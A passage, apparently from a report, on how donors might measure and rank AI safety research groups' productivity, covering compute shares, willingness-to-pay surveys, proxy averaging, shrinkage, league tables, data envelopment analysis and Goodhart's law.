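The price of compute is uncertain too. Anthropic has said that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that the company sells less compute to customers than it could, and therefore values research compute at more than the revenue it would earn from them. This inference uses input choices sensibly, because it relies on a real alternative that managers rejected. However, it applies to research as a whole, and Gan notes that the value includes staying ahead of rivals. The inference also implies that the accounting cost of the safety team's compute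 is lower than what the company gives up by providing it.

Even an exact figure for safety's share of compute would still measure the managers' judgment. In Gan's models, the part of safety learning that needs dedicated compute grows with the square root of that share. If managers move compute between teams until the last unit is worth the same everywhere, and the value of other uses stays the same, safety's share is proportional to (pα)². If the share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, pα would have risen by about 41 percent. The safety team might have become more productive (a higher α), or the managers might have become more worried about an accident or about customers who dislike badly behaved models (a higher p).

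More companies may eventually publish figures like these. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they distribute compute and what share of their research spending goes to capital. It also suggests that governments set up confidential reporting, since some of the figures are commercially sensitive. Separate accounts for safety teams would give evaluators much better information about inputs, which any measure of productivity needs, but they would still need another source of information about output.

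### What market prices can reveal about AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows what economists can learn from inputs that do have prices. Whitfill and Wu studied whether a shortage of compute would stop AI from rapidly improving itself, which depends partly on how easily companies can replace experiments with more thinking about which experiments to run.

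Their production function is more flexible than the Cobb-Douglas one. It implies that a company which minimises its costs will choose

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln[γ/(1−γ)]

The new term σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the mix responds to prices. At σ = 1 the formula is the same as the earlier one, and doubling the wage relative to the price of compute doubles compute per researcher. At σ = 2 it quadruples compute per researcher, and at σ = 0 it has no effect. The productivity multiplier in the full model cancels here, as α did, so Whitfill and Wu can estimate σ without observing the quality of anyone's research.

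The data were 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The simplest version of the model gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so doubling wages relative to the price of compute would multiply compute per employee by about six. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had used far more of it per person, as they would if it could readily replace labour.

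In the other version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though chips became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of error in the data are too small to explain the gap between the two versions' results, so the answer depends mainly on which version is right.

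The data are also weak. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from one report about OpenAI in 2024, assuming that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption is a particular problem for the second version because it fixes the number of large experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the version's very close fit to the data is less impressive than it looks.

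A reader of an earlier draft made the more basic objection that AI companies' spending looks far from optimal. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. In a Cobb-Douglas function, these guesses make researchers about 2.5 times as important as compute, so the company should spend about 2.5 times as much on them. The reader thought it spent only 0.28 times as much, about a ninth of that. Reported figures for OpenAI in 2024, $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, give a ratio of 0.7, which reduces the discrepancy to a factor of 3.5.

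If spending revealed γ, OpenAI's figures would imply a γ of 0.59, whereas the reader's guesses about output imply 0.29. Those guesses could easily be wrong, since nobody has doubled a company's researchers and held everything else constant. But companies may also be unable to hire good researchers as fast as they would like, or may buy extra chips now because they fear a shortage later, and in either case their spending doesn't reveal γ. Safety groups usually have less freedom to adjust their inputs than whole companies do, so this objection probably applies more strongly to them.

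### When better researchers change the mix

The value of σ matters for comparing safety groups because productivity can affect how much compute a group uses per researcher. It has no effect when it makes compute and researchers more useful in equal proportion. But suppose each researcher at Group N does the work of two at Group M, while the two groups' chips are equally useful. If both groups face the same prices, N's compute per researcher will be 2^(1−σ) times M's.

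| σ | N's compute per researcher, relative to M's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | The same |
| 2.58 | 0.33 times |

Better researchers need more compute if their work requires experiments, but less if careful thought can replace experiments. A donor who sees a group using a lot of compute per person could therefore conclude that its researchers are unusually good or unusually bad, depending on which version of Whitfill and Wu's model is right. The donor would be most interested in permanent differences between groups, but Whitfill and Wu remove such differences between companies to get a cleaner estimate of σ.

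AI agents make a group's mix of compute and labour harder to interpret, because they turn compute into a kind of labour. Whitfill and Wu could assume that AI had contributed nothing to research labour before 2025. By August 2026, according to Soni, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform for research and engineering. A group with 10 researchers might use 50 units of compute for experiments and another 20 to run agents that do the work of 10 more people. It would appear to use 7 units of compute per researcher, but if the agents are counted as labour, it uses only 2.5 units of experimental compute per worker. An evaluator would need to know how the group divided its compute between experiments and agents.

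### Valuing output at what it cost

An evaluator who has good records of inputs but no measure of output could assume that the output is worth what it cost. Statisticians who compile national accounts have long done this for government services that nobody buys, such as defence and policing. They add a department's spending on staff and supplies to the wear on its buildings and equipment, and record the total as the value of its output.

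This convention lets statisticians include the government in the size of the economy, but it fixes measured productivity in advance. If output equals cost, every department records exactly one dollar of output per dollar of input. A police force that learns to solve twice as many crimes with the same budget has the same recorded output as before. Statisticians treat a pay rise for officers as inflation, so recorded output grows only when the force uses more inputs, and measured productivity growth is always zero.

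The convention would assign $3 million of output to each of Groups M and N in the earlier example, although N produces three times as much as M. If M received its compute as free credits, its accounts might show only the $2 million it spent on researchers, which would reduce its recorded output by a third.

Even people who would reject this convention can end up using something close to it. Ranking groups by the money they have raised treats their inputs as their output. The Center for AI Safety's quality-adjusted research years also measure an input. In Gan's models, a given share of compute produces the same growth in knowledge whoever uses it. That is reasonable for studying a regulator's choices, but it means the models can't show which group uses compute best.

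Since the late 1990s, British statisticians have measured much of the public sector's output by counting activities such as lessons taught and operations performed, with some adjustments for quality, so measured productivity can rise or fall. The nearest equivalent for safety research would be to count papers, software tools and trained researchers, and somebody would have to decide how many papers a good tool is worth.

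## Can willingness to pay stand in for the missing prices?

If a group's purchases don't reveal its productivity, an evaluator could offer it something, such as another researcher, and ask how much it would pay. The more the group expects to achieve with another researcher, the more it should be willing to give up to get one. The most it would give up is its willingness to pay (WTP). In July 2025, Bertolotti and colleagues published a method that uses WTP to estimate productivity when nobody can observe the output or the prices of the inputs, and applied it to American professors.

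### The value of one extra unit

In the simplest version, a producer turns X units of an input into αX units of output, and each unit of output is worth p to the producer. Obtaining the input costs X^c, where c is greater than 1, so each unit costs more than the last. The producer chooses X to maximize pαX − X^c.

Now an experimenter offers the producer one more unit from outside its usual supply. If the producer accepts and pays its full WTP, its profit is

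pα(X + 1) − X^c − WTP = (pαX − X^c) + pα − WTP

The part in brackets is the profit without the offer, so the producer's best choice of X is the same as before. The producer breaks even on the offer when WTP equals pα, which gives

α = WTP ÷ p

The cost exponent c has dropped out. In the previous section, two producers with different costs both chose a size of 10, so their size revealed nothing about which was more productive. The offer separates them:

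| | c = 2, pα = 20 | c = 3, pα = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Size chosen | 10 | 10 |
| Profit | 100 | 2,000 |
| Profit with one free unit added | 120 | 2,300 |
| WTP for the unit | 20 | 300 |

If p is the same for both producers, the evaluator can infer, without seeing any output or bill, that the second is 15 times as productive as the first.

### Four assumptions

The evaluator usually has to know how much of the input each producer already plans to use. The example above is an exception, because every unit of input adds the same amount of output. Suppose instead that output is α√X, so returns diminish. A group with an α of 2 and 100 units of compute would gain about 0.1 units of output from one more unit of compute, and so would a group with an α of 1 and 25 units. Both groups would offer the same amount for that extra unit, so the evaluator could tell that the first is twice as productive only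 by knowing how much compute each already has.

The evaluator must also know p or predict it from things like a producer's field or job, and producers must be unable to change p. If p varies in ways the evaluator can't see, the evaluator can't tell whether a high offer comes from a producer that is productive or one that values output highly.

Willingness to pay can stand in for the missing prices only if more output and more money always make the producer better off. A charity that has to return any unspent grant money might offer nearly all of its grant for one researcher, because it has no better use for the money.

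Finally, the cost of the input must rise faster than the amount the producer buys. Bertolotti and colleagues call this perhaps their least intuitive assumption, and it fails for any group that can rent as much compute as it likes at list price. Suppose a unit of compute costs $20,000. One group gets a benefit worth $400,000 × √X from X units, and another gets $800,000 × √X. The first rents 100 units and the second rents 400, since at those amounts one more unit is worth $20,000 to each. If the experimenter offers them a unit, each can rent one fewer and save $20,000. Both are therefore willing to pay $20,000, even though one gets twice as much from the same compute.

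The method still works when the price is fixed if something else makes it hard to grow. Bertolotti and colleagues give the example of a firm that pays every worker the same wage but finds it increasingly hard to hire more. If the experimenter supplies workers without that difficulty, the firm will offer the full value of what they produce. A safety group's offer for a trained researcher it didn't have to recruit would therefore be more informative than its offer for ordinary cloud computing. Its offer for access to an unreleased model would be more informative still, because most groups can't buy that access at any price.

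### Offering professors a pay cut

The data came from *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed professors at roughly 150 American universities that do a lot of research. Of the 131,672 people emailed, 4,388 (3.3 percent) responded. Bertolotti and colleagues analysed the 4,003 respondents who were professors, did some research and drew a salary from their university.

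Such a low response rate could have produced an unusual sample, but the respondents had similar publication and grant records to the people who didn't reply, and their universities had only about 5 percent less research funding. The survey team also randomly varied the rewards and reminders, which let Bertolotti and colleagues test whether the kind of person who responds would pay unusually much or little. They found no sign of this.

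The survey asked each professor to imagine four offers from their university, each lasting five years:

| Offer | Effect on salary |
|---|---|
| $250,000 more in guaranteed research funding | Lower |
| $1 million more in guaranteed research funding | Lower |
| No administrative duties | Lower |
| 20 more hours of duties a month | Higher |

For each offer, professors gave the lowest salary at which they would accept. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administrative duties. The $68 seems reasonable, since the median salary of $140,000 and the median working week of 48 hours work out to about $56 an hour. The 10 cents is low, but professors have to spend the funding on research, and other people get much of the benefit.

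The answers also varied in sensible ways. Professors with higher hourly pay offered more to avoid duties, and those who spent more time raising money offered more for guaranteed funding. Professors also said how much they would pay for fast internet at home, which served as a check because it should be unrelated to how good they are at research. These answers were slightly correlated with their offers for research inputs, so some people probably give high or low numbers whatever the question.

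### From offers to productivity

A professor's decisions are more complicated than those in the simple example, so Bertolotti and colleagues built a model in which professors care about salary, research output and free time. Output is a Cobb-Douglas function of funding and research time, and each professor has their own productivity α and funding intensity γ.

Research time has no market price, so the model values each hour of it at what the professor would have raised by fundraising instead. For example, suppose a professor raises $100 per hour of fundraising, does 1,000 hours of research a year and has a research budget of $50,000. The research time is then worth $100,000, and γ is 50,000 ÷ (50,000 + 100,000) = 1/3.

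Bertolotti and colleagues infer α from how much a professor chooses to work. Someone who gives up a lot of free time for research must expect to achieve a lot, unless they enjoy working or care unusually strongly about the results. To allow for these exceptions, the researchers estimate how professors value salary, output and free time, and let these tastes vary with a single index built from characteristics such as age, rank and type of research. They choose the estimates that best predict the salaries professors stated in response to the four offers.

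A professor's own offer therefore has only a small effect on their productivity estimate. Two professors with the same funding, working hours and characteristics would get the same α even if one had offered far more than the other. The model also isn't very good at predicting individual offers. For the $250,000 offer, its median error was about 6 percent of the stated salary, or roughly $8,000 a year for a typical professor, which is more than the $5,000 annual pay cut the funding is worth at 10 cents on the dollar.

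### How much do researchers differ?

Within broad fields, the professor at the 90th percentile of estimated productivity was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. Adjusting further for characteristics such as rank, age and type of research reduced the ratio to about 29. The same ratio for manufacturing firms is usually between 1.5 and 5.

Groups would differ less than individuals, because a group averages over its members. If groups of ten were drawn at random from a population with a ratio of 29, and everyone had the same resources, the ratio between groups would be about four or five. Real groups don't hire at random, so the true ratio could be larger. But a donor choosing between groups shouldn't expect differences as large as those found between professors.

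Professors with higher estimated productivity had also published more and received more citations. This is encouraging, though productivity, field and the other controls together explained only 15 to 20 percent of the variation in publication records. Citations were about as unequal as productivity, with a ratio of 56, but the most cited professors weren't necessarily the most productive. The professors also knew their own records when they took the survey, so the correlation may arise partly because people with many citations think well of themselves.

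Bertolotti and colleagues then used the model to simulate moving guaranteed funding and duties between professors in the same broad field, keeping the totals fixed and letting professors change their working hours in response. Total output rose by 130 to 160 percent, almost entirely because of the changes in funding. Without this reallocation, universities and funders would need to increase total research budgets by about 40 percent to get the same improvement. In a September 2025 revision, they put the cost of that increase at about $60,000 per professor a year, or $14 billion across the population they surveyed.

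If these results are right, funders would struggle to tell from a CV who deserves more money. Rank, age, sex and type of research explained little of the gap between what professors had and what they would get under the model. Professors with more publications tended to have slightly more than their estimated productivity justified. But Bertolotti and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns could also come from faults in the model.

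They treat both the spread in productivity and the gains from moving resources as plausible upper bounds. The method measures what professors believe before they do the research and relies on answers to hypothetical questions. Errors in beliefs or answers can look like differences in productivity. If such errors made up half of the variation behind the ratio of 29, the true ratio would be about 11, assuming the logarithms of productivity follow a bell curve.

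### When groups value risk reduction differently

Bertolotti and colleagues suggest that the method could be useful for nonprofits, whose output is often too varied for people to agree on a proxy. Safety groups fit that description, but they probably differ a lot in how much they value their output. In this invented example, each group says how much it would pay for one more researcher:

| | Value of a unit of output (p) | Productivity (α) | Offer | Estimated α if p is $100,000 for all |
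|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Q | $100,000 | 2 | $200,000 | 2 |
| Group V | $400,000 | 2 | $800,000 | 8 |
| Group Z | $100,000 | 4 | $400,000 | 4 |

A researcher would achieve the same at V as at Q, but V offers four times as much because it values risk reduction four times as highly. An evaluator who assumed that p was the same everywhere would conclude that V was four times as productive as Q. They would also rank V above Z, even though Z is twice as productive as V.

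Differences of this size are quite possible, because p depends on beliefs about the danger. Two groups could be equally productive and value each percentage point of risk equally, but one that puts the background risk at 75 percent would offer about four times as much as one that puts it at 10 percent. An evaluator could correct for this by asking each group how large it thinks the risk is. Correcting for V caring more about each point would be harder, because asking how much a point is worth is another question about willingness to pay.

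Economists have met a similar problem in scientists' wages. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* studies companies that let their researchers publish and follow their own interests. Scientists may accept lower pay for this freedom because they enjoy it, but the freedom may also make the company more productive, and the company may share some of the gains by paying them more. The wage reflects both effects. Similarly, a safety researcher who would take a large pay cut for more compute might be very productive or very worried about AI.

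The estimates for professors depended heavily on how the model treated tastes. When Bertolotti and colleagues assumed that everyone had the same tastes, the estimated gain in output from moving resources rose from 160 to 250 percent. They had data on thousands of professors, with dozens of facts about each one, to help separate taste from productivity. There are far fewer safety groups, so an evaluator would have to rely more on assumptions to do the same.

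### What a nonprofit gives up when it pays

Willingness to pay is also harder to interpret when a nonprofit pays from its own budget. A professor who takes a pay cut gives up holidays or a bigger house, whose value doesn't depend on how good the professor is at research. But a nonprofit that cares only about its mission gives up other research, which is also more valuable if the group is very productive.

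| | Ordinary group | Productive group | Group with idle cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output from one more researcher | 1 unit | 3 units | 1 unit |
| Output from another $100,000 | 0.5 units | 1.5 units | 0.1 units |
| Most it would pay for the researcher | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |

The productive group gets three times as much output from the researcher as the ordinary group does, but it also gets three times as much from the same money, so the two groups make the same offer. Productivity cancels out of the offer, as it does out of a group's mix of inputs. The highest offer comes from the group that has more money than it can use well, so an evaluator who used these offers to measure productivity would send the researcher to the wrong group.

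Safety teams inside AI companies present the same difficulty. A team leader could say how many researchers the team would give up for more compute. The answer would help an evaluator estimate how compute-intensive the work is, but productivity would again cancel out of the trade-off.

Willingness to pay reveals productivity only if the value of the payment doesn't depend on the group's research. Salaries meet this condition, so an evaluator could ask individual safety researchers the professors' questions. But the researchers' answers would depend on their finances and dedication as well as their work. A researcher with savings and no children might offer twice as much as an equally productive colleague with a mortgage.

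### Overconfidence and exaggeration

Even an honest offer shows only how productive a group thinks it is. If every group overestimated itself by the same factor, the ranking would still be correct. But groups probably differ in confidence, so an evaluator who picks the highest offer will tend to pick an overconfident group. Suppose ten groups are equally productive, and each typically misjudges its own productivity by a factor of two in either direction. On average, the most confident of the ten will think it is nearly three times as productive as it is.

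Safety groups, like professors, get some feedback from journals, students and colleagues, but nobody can tell the groups how much risk they have removed. A group might be completely wrong about its productivity for years, and its offers would not show the error.

Groups would also have a reason to exaggerate if they knew funders would see their answers. The professors were answering an academic survey, and no grant depended on what they said. A safety group that expected a donor to favour high offers could name any figure, since it wouldn't have to pay it.

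In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described a way to ask people what they would pay for something so that they do best by answering truthfully. A group states the most it would pay for, say, a block of compute, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the group's figure, the group has to buy at that price. Otherwise there is no sale. Suppose the compute is worth $300,000 to the group. If it says $500,000 and the price turns out to be $400,000, it loses $100,000. If it says $200,000 and the price is $250,000, it misses a gain of $50,000.

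Bertolotti and colleagues recommend developing this approach, but they point out that it would involve tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. It would also fail unless the experimenter kept the answers secret from other funders, who most want to know which groups are productive. If those funders could see the answers, a group could sensibly accept a loss of $100,000 on compute because looking productive might help it win a $1 million grant.

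### What would make up for losing a hire?

We know of no application of the full method to AI safety groups, although one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from surveys in which 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, asked leaders of organisations connected with effective altruism how much their recent hires were worth. These organisations appear to have included at least one safety group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

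In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), leaders estimated how much money would have made up for not having a typical recent hire. The median answer for going three years without a junior hire was $250,000, and about a third of the answers were above $500,000. Some leaders gave figures above $10 million for a senior hire.

The next year's answers were also high. According to *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018), organisations would usually forgo more than $1 million in donations to get the right person into a senior role three years earlier, and several hundred thousand dollars for a junior role.

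Readers wondered why organisations that valued staff so highly didn't hire more of them. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, 80,000 Hours estimated that the organisations had hired about 30 to 50 people over the previous year, and noted that they sometimes rejected candidates who seemed qualified. 80,000 Hours also accepted that the survey answers might be wrong.

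Slow hiring doesn't prove that the leaders exaggerated, though, because difficulty adding staff could explain both the slow hiring and the high figures. An organisation that could easily hire equally good people at the going wage would lose little when one of them left. It would value a particular person at hundreds of thousands of dollars only if replacements were hard to find, train or manage. The cost of hiring would then rise with the number of people hired, as the WTP method requires.

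These surveys would be a poor way to rank safety groups even if every answer were accurate. The money would go to the organisation that lost the hire, and a more productive organisation would get more from both the money and the hire. Productivity therefore cancels out, and organisations with plenty of cash give the highest figures because extra money is worth less to them. The 2017 question also asked what would compensate for a loss, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A recent hire may also be worth much more than the next one, because an organisation normally hires the best candidate first.

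80,000 Hours became more cautious about what such surveys showed. In April 2019 it added a warning to *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), its page about the second survey. It wrote that the term "talent gaps" had confused people and that it was more useful to discuss the particular skills each problem needs.

In at least one later attempt, in 2024, 25 attendees of a meeting for leaders in effective altruism answered questions about the value of different kinds of hire. A shorter version of the survey for other organisations got only seven responses. Both samples are too small to support many conclusions about individual safety groups.

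### Asking groups about each other

An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by asking each group to value the same input at several groups, including its own. Suppose Groups Q and V both know that they are equally productive. Q would pay $200,000 for one more researcher at either group, and V would pay $800,000. V's offers are four times Q's, but the ratio between each group's own two offers is 1, which correctly shows that the groups are equally productive.

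Taking the ratio of a group's two offers cancels p, which appears in both. It also cancels the value of whatever the group would give up to pay, so the question works even for a nonprofit spending its own budget. The question would have to be about something groups can't freely buy, such as a trained researcher, because otherwise both offers could equal the market price.

The answers would then resemble the relative values that Sempere collected, with the groups as the experts. The groups would know more about their own work than an outside panel does, but they would have a reason to overrate themselves. An evaluator could leave out each group's opinion of itself and compare only its opinions of the others. If Q, V and Z each valued a researcher at the other two groups, the evaluator would have one ratio for each pair of groups and could check whether the three ratios were consistent.

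Groups might still favour their friends, and they often don't know what their rivals have left unpublished. This approach also loses the main advantage of the original method, that producers only have to know about themselves. A survey of individual researchers would keep that advantage but would need a far higher response rate than the professors' survey had. If the field has about 600 technical researchers, a 3.3 percent response rate would produce 20 replies, or fewer than one for most groups.

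## How should imperfect measures be combined into a ranking?

None of the measures described so far is accurate enough to rank safety groups on its own. A donor could average several, such as citations, a contest result and a panel's opinion. Averaging helps less if the measures are wrong for the same reasons.

### Averaging several measures

A simple model treats each proxy as the truth plus a mistake:

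score = true productivity + error

Suppose true productivity has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1 across groups, and the error also has a variance of 1. Half of the variation in scores is then real, so the proxy's reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. Averaging n such proxies keeps the true part and shrinks the error. If the errors of any two proxies have a correlation of c, then

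reliability of the average = 1 ÷ (1 + [1 + (n − 1)c] ÷ n)

The last column below gives the chance that the average puts two randomly chosen groups in the right order, if productivity and errors both follow bell curves.

| Proxies averaged | Correlation between errors | Reliability | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 77% |
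| 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 80% |

If the proxies' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, an average of ten proxies is slightly less reliable than an average of two whose errors are independent. If each proxy's error also varies as much as the groups' true productivity does, averaging even a thousand of them would not raise the reliability above 0.67.

An average can also be less reliable than the best proxy in it. Suppose a second proxy has an independent error with a variance of 4. The simple average of the two then has a reliability of 0.44, so the donor would do better to use the first proxy alone. Giving the first proxy four times the weight of the second would raise the reliability to 0.56. But to choose those weights, the donor would need to know how far each proxy typically differs from true productivity, which nobody has observed.

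### Why proxies share errors

Fame probably raises a group's panel scores as well as its citations, since hurried panel members may have little except reputation to judge by. Some may also have seen the citation counts, in which case a group whose citations are too high by luck will also get too high a panel score.

Secrecy lowers several measures at once, because a group that publishes nothing will also have few citations and few outsiders who can vouch for it.

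A group's fame has much less influence on a contest that runs each group's program on hidden models than on citations or a panel's opinion. Adding a contest result to a panel's opinion would therefore probably provide more information than adding citations. The contest and the panel might still share some errors, since a team with access to better models could do well in contests and also write papers that impress a panel.

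Agreement between two proxies doesn't show that they are reliable, because they may share errors. In the model, two proxies with independent errors have a correlation of 0.5, while two whose errors are correlated at 0.5 have a correlation of 0.75, even though the average of the second pair is less reliable. Two proxies unrelated to productivity could also correlate at 0.75 if fame accounted for three quarters of the variation in each. Adding a third proxy that fame also affects wouldn't reveal the problem.

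To test whether fame explains part of the agreement between a panel's scores and citations, an evaluator could hide the authors' names from half of the panel. Much weaker agreement in that half would be some evidence that it does. The test would be imperfect in a small field, where readers can often guess who wrote a paper.

### Pulling scores toward the mean

A group with a very high score has probably had some luck as well as being good. Before comparing groups, an evaluator should therefore move each score toward the average, a correction that statisticians call shrinkage:

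estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

Suppose a donor ranks ten groups with a proxy whose reliability is 0.5. The top group will typically score about 2.2 points above the average, but its expected true productivity is only 1.1 points above.

Shrinkage can change the order of the groups only if some scores are more reliable than others, as when the evaluator knows more about some groups. In this example, reviewers rate papers out of 100 and the average group deserves 50. Groups' true averages have a standard deviation of 10, and the rating of a single paper typically misses its group's true average by 30.

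| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4 | 40 |
| Average rating | 70 | 62 |
| Reliability | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 56 | 60 |

The small group has the higher rating, but the large group is probably more productive. This puts an excellent small group at a disadvantage, because its estimate can't be high until it has produced more work. A donor might still give the small group a modest grant, partly to learn whether it is excellent.

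The calculation also assumes that both groups belong to the same population. If theorists and company teams have different averages, each group's score should move toward the average for its own kind, and somebody has to classify each group. The calculation also assumes a bell curve. If a tenth of researchers do most of the good, as one version of the microdoom model assumed, the formula could pull a truly exceptional group much too far down. Using logarithms would reduce this problem.

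### How uncertain are league tables?

Even shrunken scores don't justify an exact ranking. *League tables and their limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) showed that league tables can establish little about schools and surgeons, even though there is far more data on them than on safety groups.

They first looked at exam results from the schools of one British local authority, where an average of 44 students per school took the exams each year. Using two years of results, they could distinguish one weak school from the top six and another from the top four, but they couldn't separate any other pair. They also couldn't say that any school had improved more than another between the two years.

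A larger dataset covered 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges, and included the students' earlier exam results. Adjusting for those results matters because a school with able students will get good results even if it teaches them badly. For students in the middle of the ability range, the correlation between adjusted and unadjusted school results was only 0.59. After the adjustment, about two thirds of pairs of schools were still too close to separate. A similar comparison of safety groups would adjust for staff, compute and access to models, which are much harder to find out than exam results.

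New York State publishes death rates for named heart surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter took 17 of the 87 surgeons, each with 222 to 762 patients, and simulated the rankings compatible with the data. They could confidently place only five of the surgeons in the top or bottom half, and only two after shrinkage. Shrinkage makes each estimate more accurate but moves the estimates closer together, so their order becomes less certain.

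In a single year, 46 percent of New York's surgeons moved from one half of the ranking to the other. Other researchers had noticed this and blamed the way the ranking adjusted for how ill patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought this much movement was inevitable among surgeons of broadly similar ability.

Rankings are especially likely to misjudge small institutions. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable" and warned that clinics with few cases may get blame or credit they don't deserve. A safety group with five papers is scored on less data than almost any clinic.

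Luck also makes low-scoring groups appear to improve. With a reliability of 0.5, a group that scores 2 points below average this year will typically score only 1 point below average next year, even if the group hasn't changed. A donor who hired a management consultant for the bottom group would probably credit the consultant with the improvement, even if the consultant had no effect.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter would still use rankings to screen for institutions at the extremes that deserve a closer look. For safety groups, an evaluator could publish a range of plausible ranks for each group, or sort the groups into a few broad bands. A donor could rely on either more than on a numbered list.

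### Letting each group choose its own weights

Even with perfectly accurate counts, an evaluator would still have to decide how many papers a good tool is worth. In *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978) proposed a way to score producers without making that decision. They had in mind public programmes whose outputs have no market price, such as schools that teach both arithmetic and swimming.

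Their method, data envelopment analysis, gives each producer the score

efficiency = weighted sum of its products ÷ weighted sum of its inputs

Each producer gets the weights that make its score as high as possible. The only limit is that no producer may score above 1 under those weights.

Suppose Groups P, R and W have identical inputs. P produces 10 papers and 1 tool, R produces 4 papers and 3 tools, and W produces 6 papers and 1.5 tools, having shared the work on one of its tools with another group. Let u be the weight on a paper and v the weight on a tool, and count each group's inputs as 1. The method chooses u and v to make W's score, 6u + 1.5v, as large as possible while keeping the other two within the limit:

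10u + v ≤ 1 for P

4u + 3v ≤ 1 for R

The best weights for W are u = 1/13 and v = 3/13, which give it a score of 10.5/13, or about 0.81. P can reach 1 by putting all the weight on papers, and R can reach 1 by putting it all on tools.

If a donor gave four sevenths of W's inputs to a copy of P and three sevenths to a copy of R, the copies would together produce about 7.4 papers and 1.9 tools. W's score means that it produces 81 percent as much of each. Ray (2014), in *Data Envelopment Analysis*, describes the method as a form of benchmarking, and W's managers could use it to see which groups they might learn from.

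A donor can't use the method to choose between P and R, or even to conclude that W is worse than both, as the totals below show. Each total is in units of one paper.

| Value of a tool | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 paper | 11 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 3 papers | 13 | 13 | 10.5 |
| 10 papers | 20 | 34 | 21 |

W is never the best of the three, but it beats R when tools are worth little and P when they are worth a lot. A donor who was sure that a tool is worth at least 4 papers could restrict the weights to that range. R would then be the only group to score 1, while P would score 0.88 and W 0.75, so the donor could rank the groups without knowing exactly how many papers a tool is worth.

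Free choice of weights also favors specialists. The only group to make videos could score 1 by putting all its weight on videos, however few it made. With a dozen safety groups and half a dozen kinds of product, most groups might score 1. Charnes and colleagues identify one kind of undeserved 1. A group with 10 papers and half a tool could score 1 by putting no weight on tools, but they wouldn't call it efficient, because P produces as many papers and more tools.

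The basic method also treats every count as exact. If P splits two of its papers in half and reports 12, W's score falls from 0.81 to 0.75 even though W's work hasn't changed. Charnes and colleagues claim to measure only relative efficiency, so a score of 1 means no other group in the comparison does better. P and R would still score 1 if none of the papers or tools reduced the risk of catastrophe.

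### When the ranking steers money

Groups have little reason to care about a ranking until money depends on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart pointed out in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when a government uses them for control. The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

In the model, a group can raise its score by becoming more productive or by increasing the error, for example by splitting papers, citing itself or entering only the contests it expects to win. If every group inflated its score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the field would lose only the time spent on inflating. But less scrupulous groups will inflate their scores more, which moves them up the ranking. If these differences in inflation add 1 to the variance of the error, reliability falls from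 0.5 to 0.33.

New York's surgeons could improve their adjusted death rates by making their patients look sicker in the records. The share of patients recorded as having congestive heart failure rose from 1.7 percent in 1989 to 7.6 percent in 1991, after the state's reporting programme began. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter cite this increase as an obvious example of gaming, though some of it may have come from more careful record-keeping.

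Rankings can also change the institutions they rank. If students choose schools by their results, the top-ranked schools can pick the best applicants, and those students partly account for the schools' later results. Similarly, a safety group that came first by luck might attract the strongest researchers and become the best group a few years later.

Incomplete measures can also misdirect people who work honestly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Their main example is paying teachers according to test scores, which might lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

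In one version of the model, a worker will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer gets nothing of value unless the unmeasured task is done. Any bonus for the measured task draws all of the worker's effort to it, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the measured task is useful and the worker doesn't mind risk.

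Suppose a group divides 10 researcher-years between writing papers and checking results, and the value of its work is the square root of (years of writing × years of checking). An even split produces 5 units of value. If a donor pays for each paper and can't see the checking, the group puts all 10 years into writing and produces nothing of value. It would still produce nothing of value if everyone worked overtime to earn more and did 12 researcher-years of writing.

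A less extreme version gives a formula for the best reward when the donor can measure one task exactly and the group would do some of the other task unpaid:

reward per extra hour = value of that hour − (hours displaced × value of an hour of the other task)

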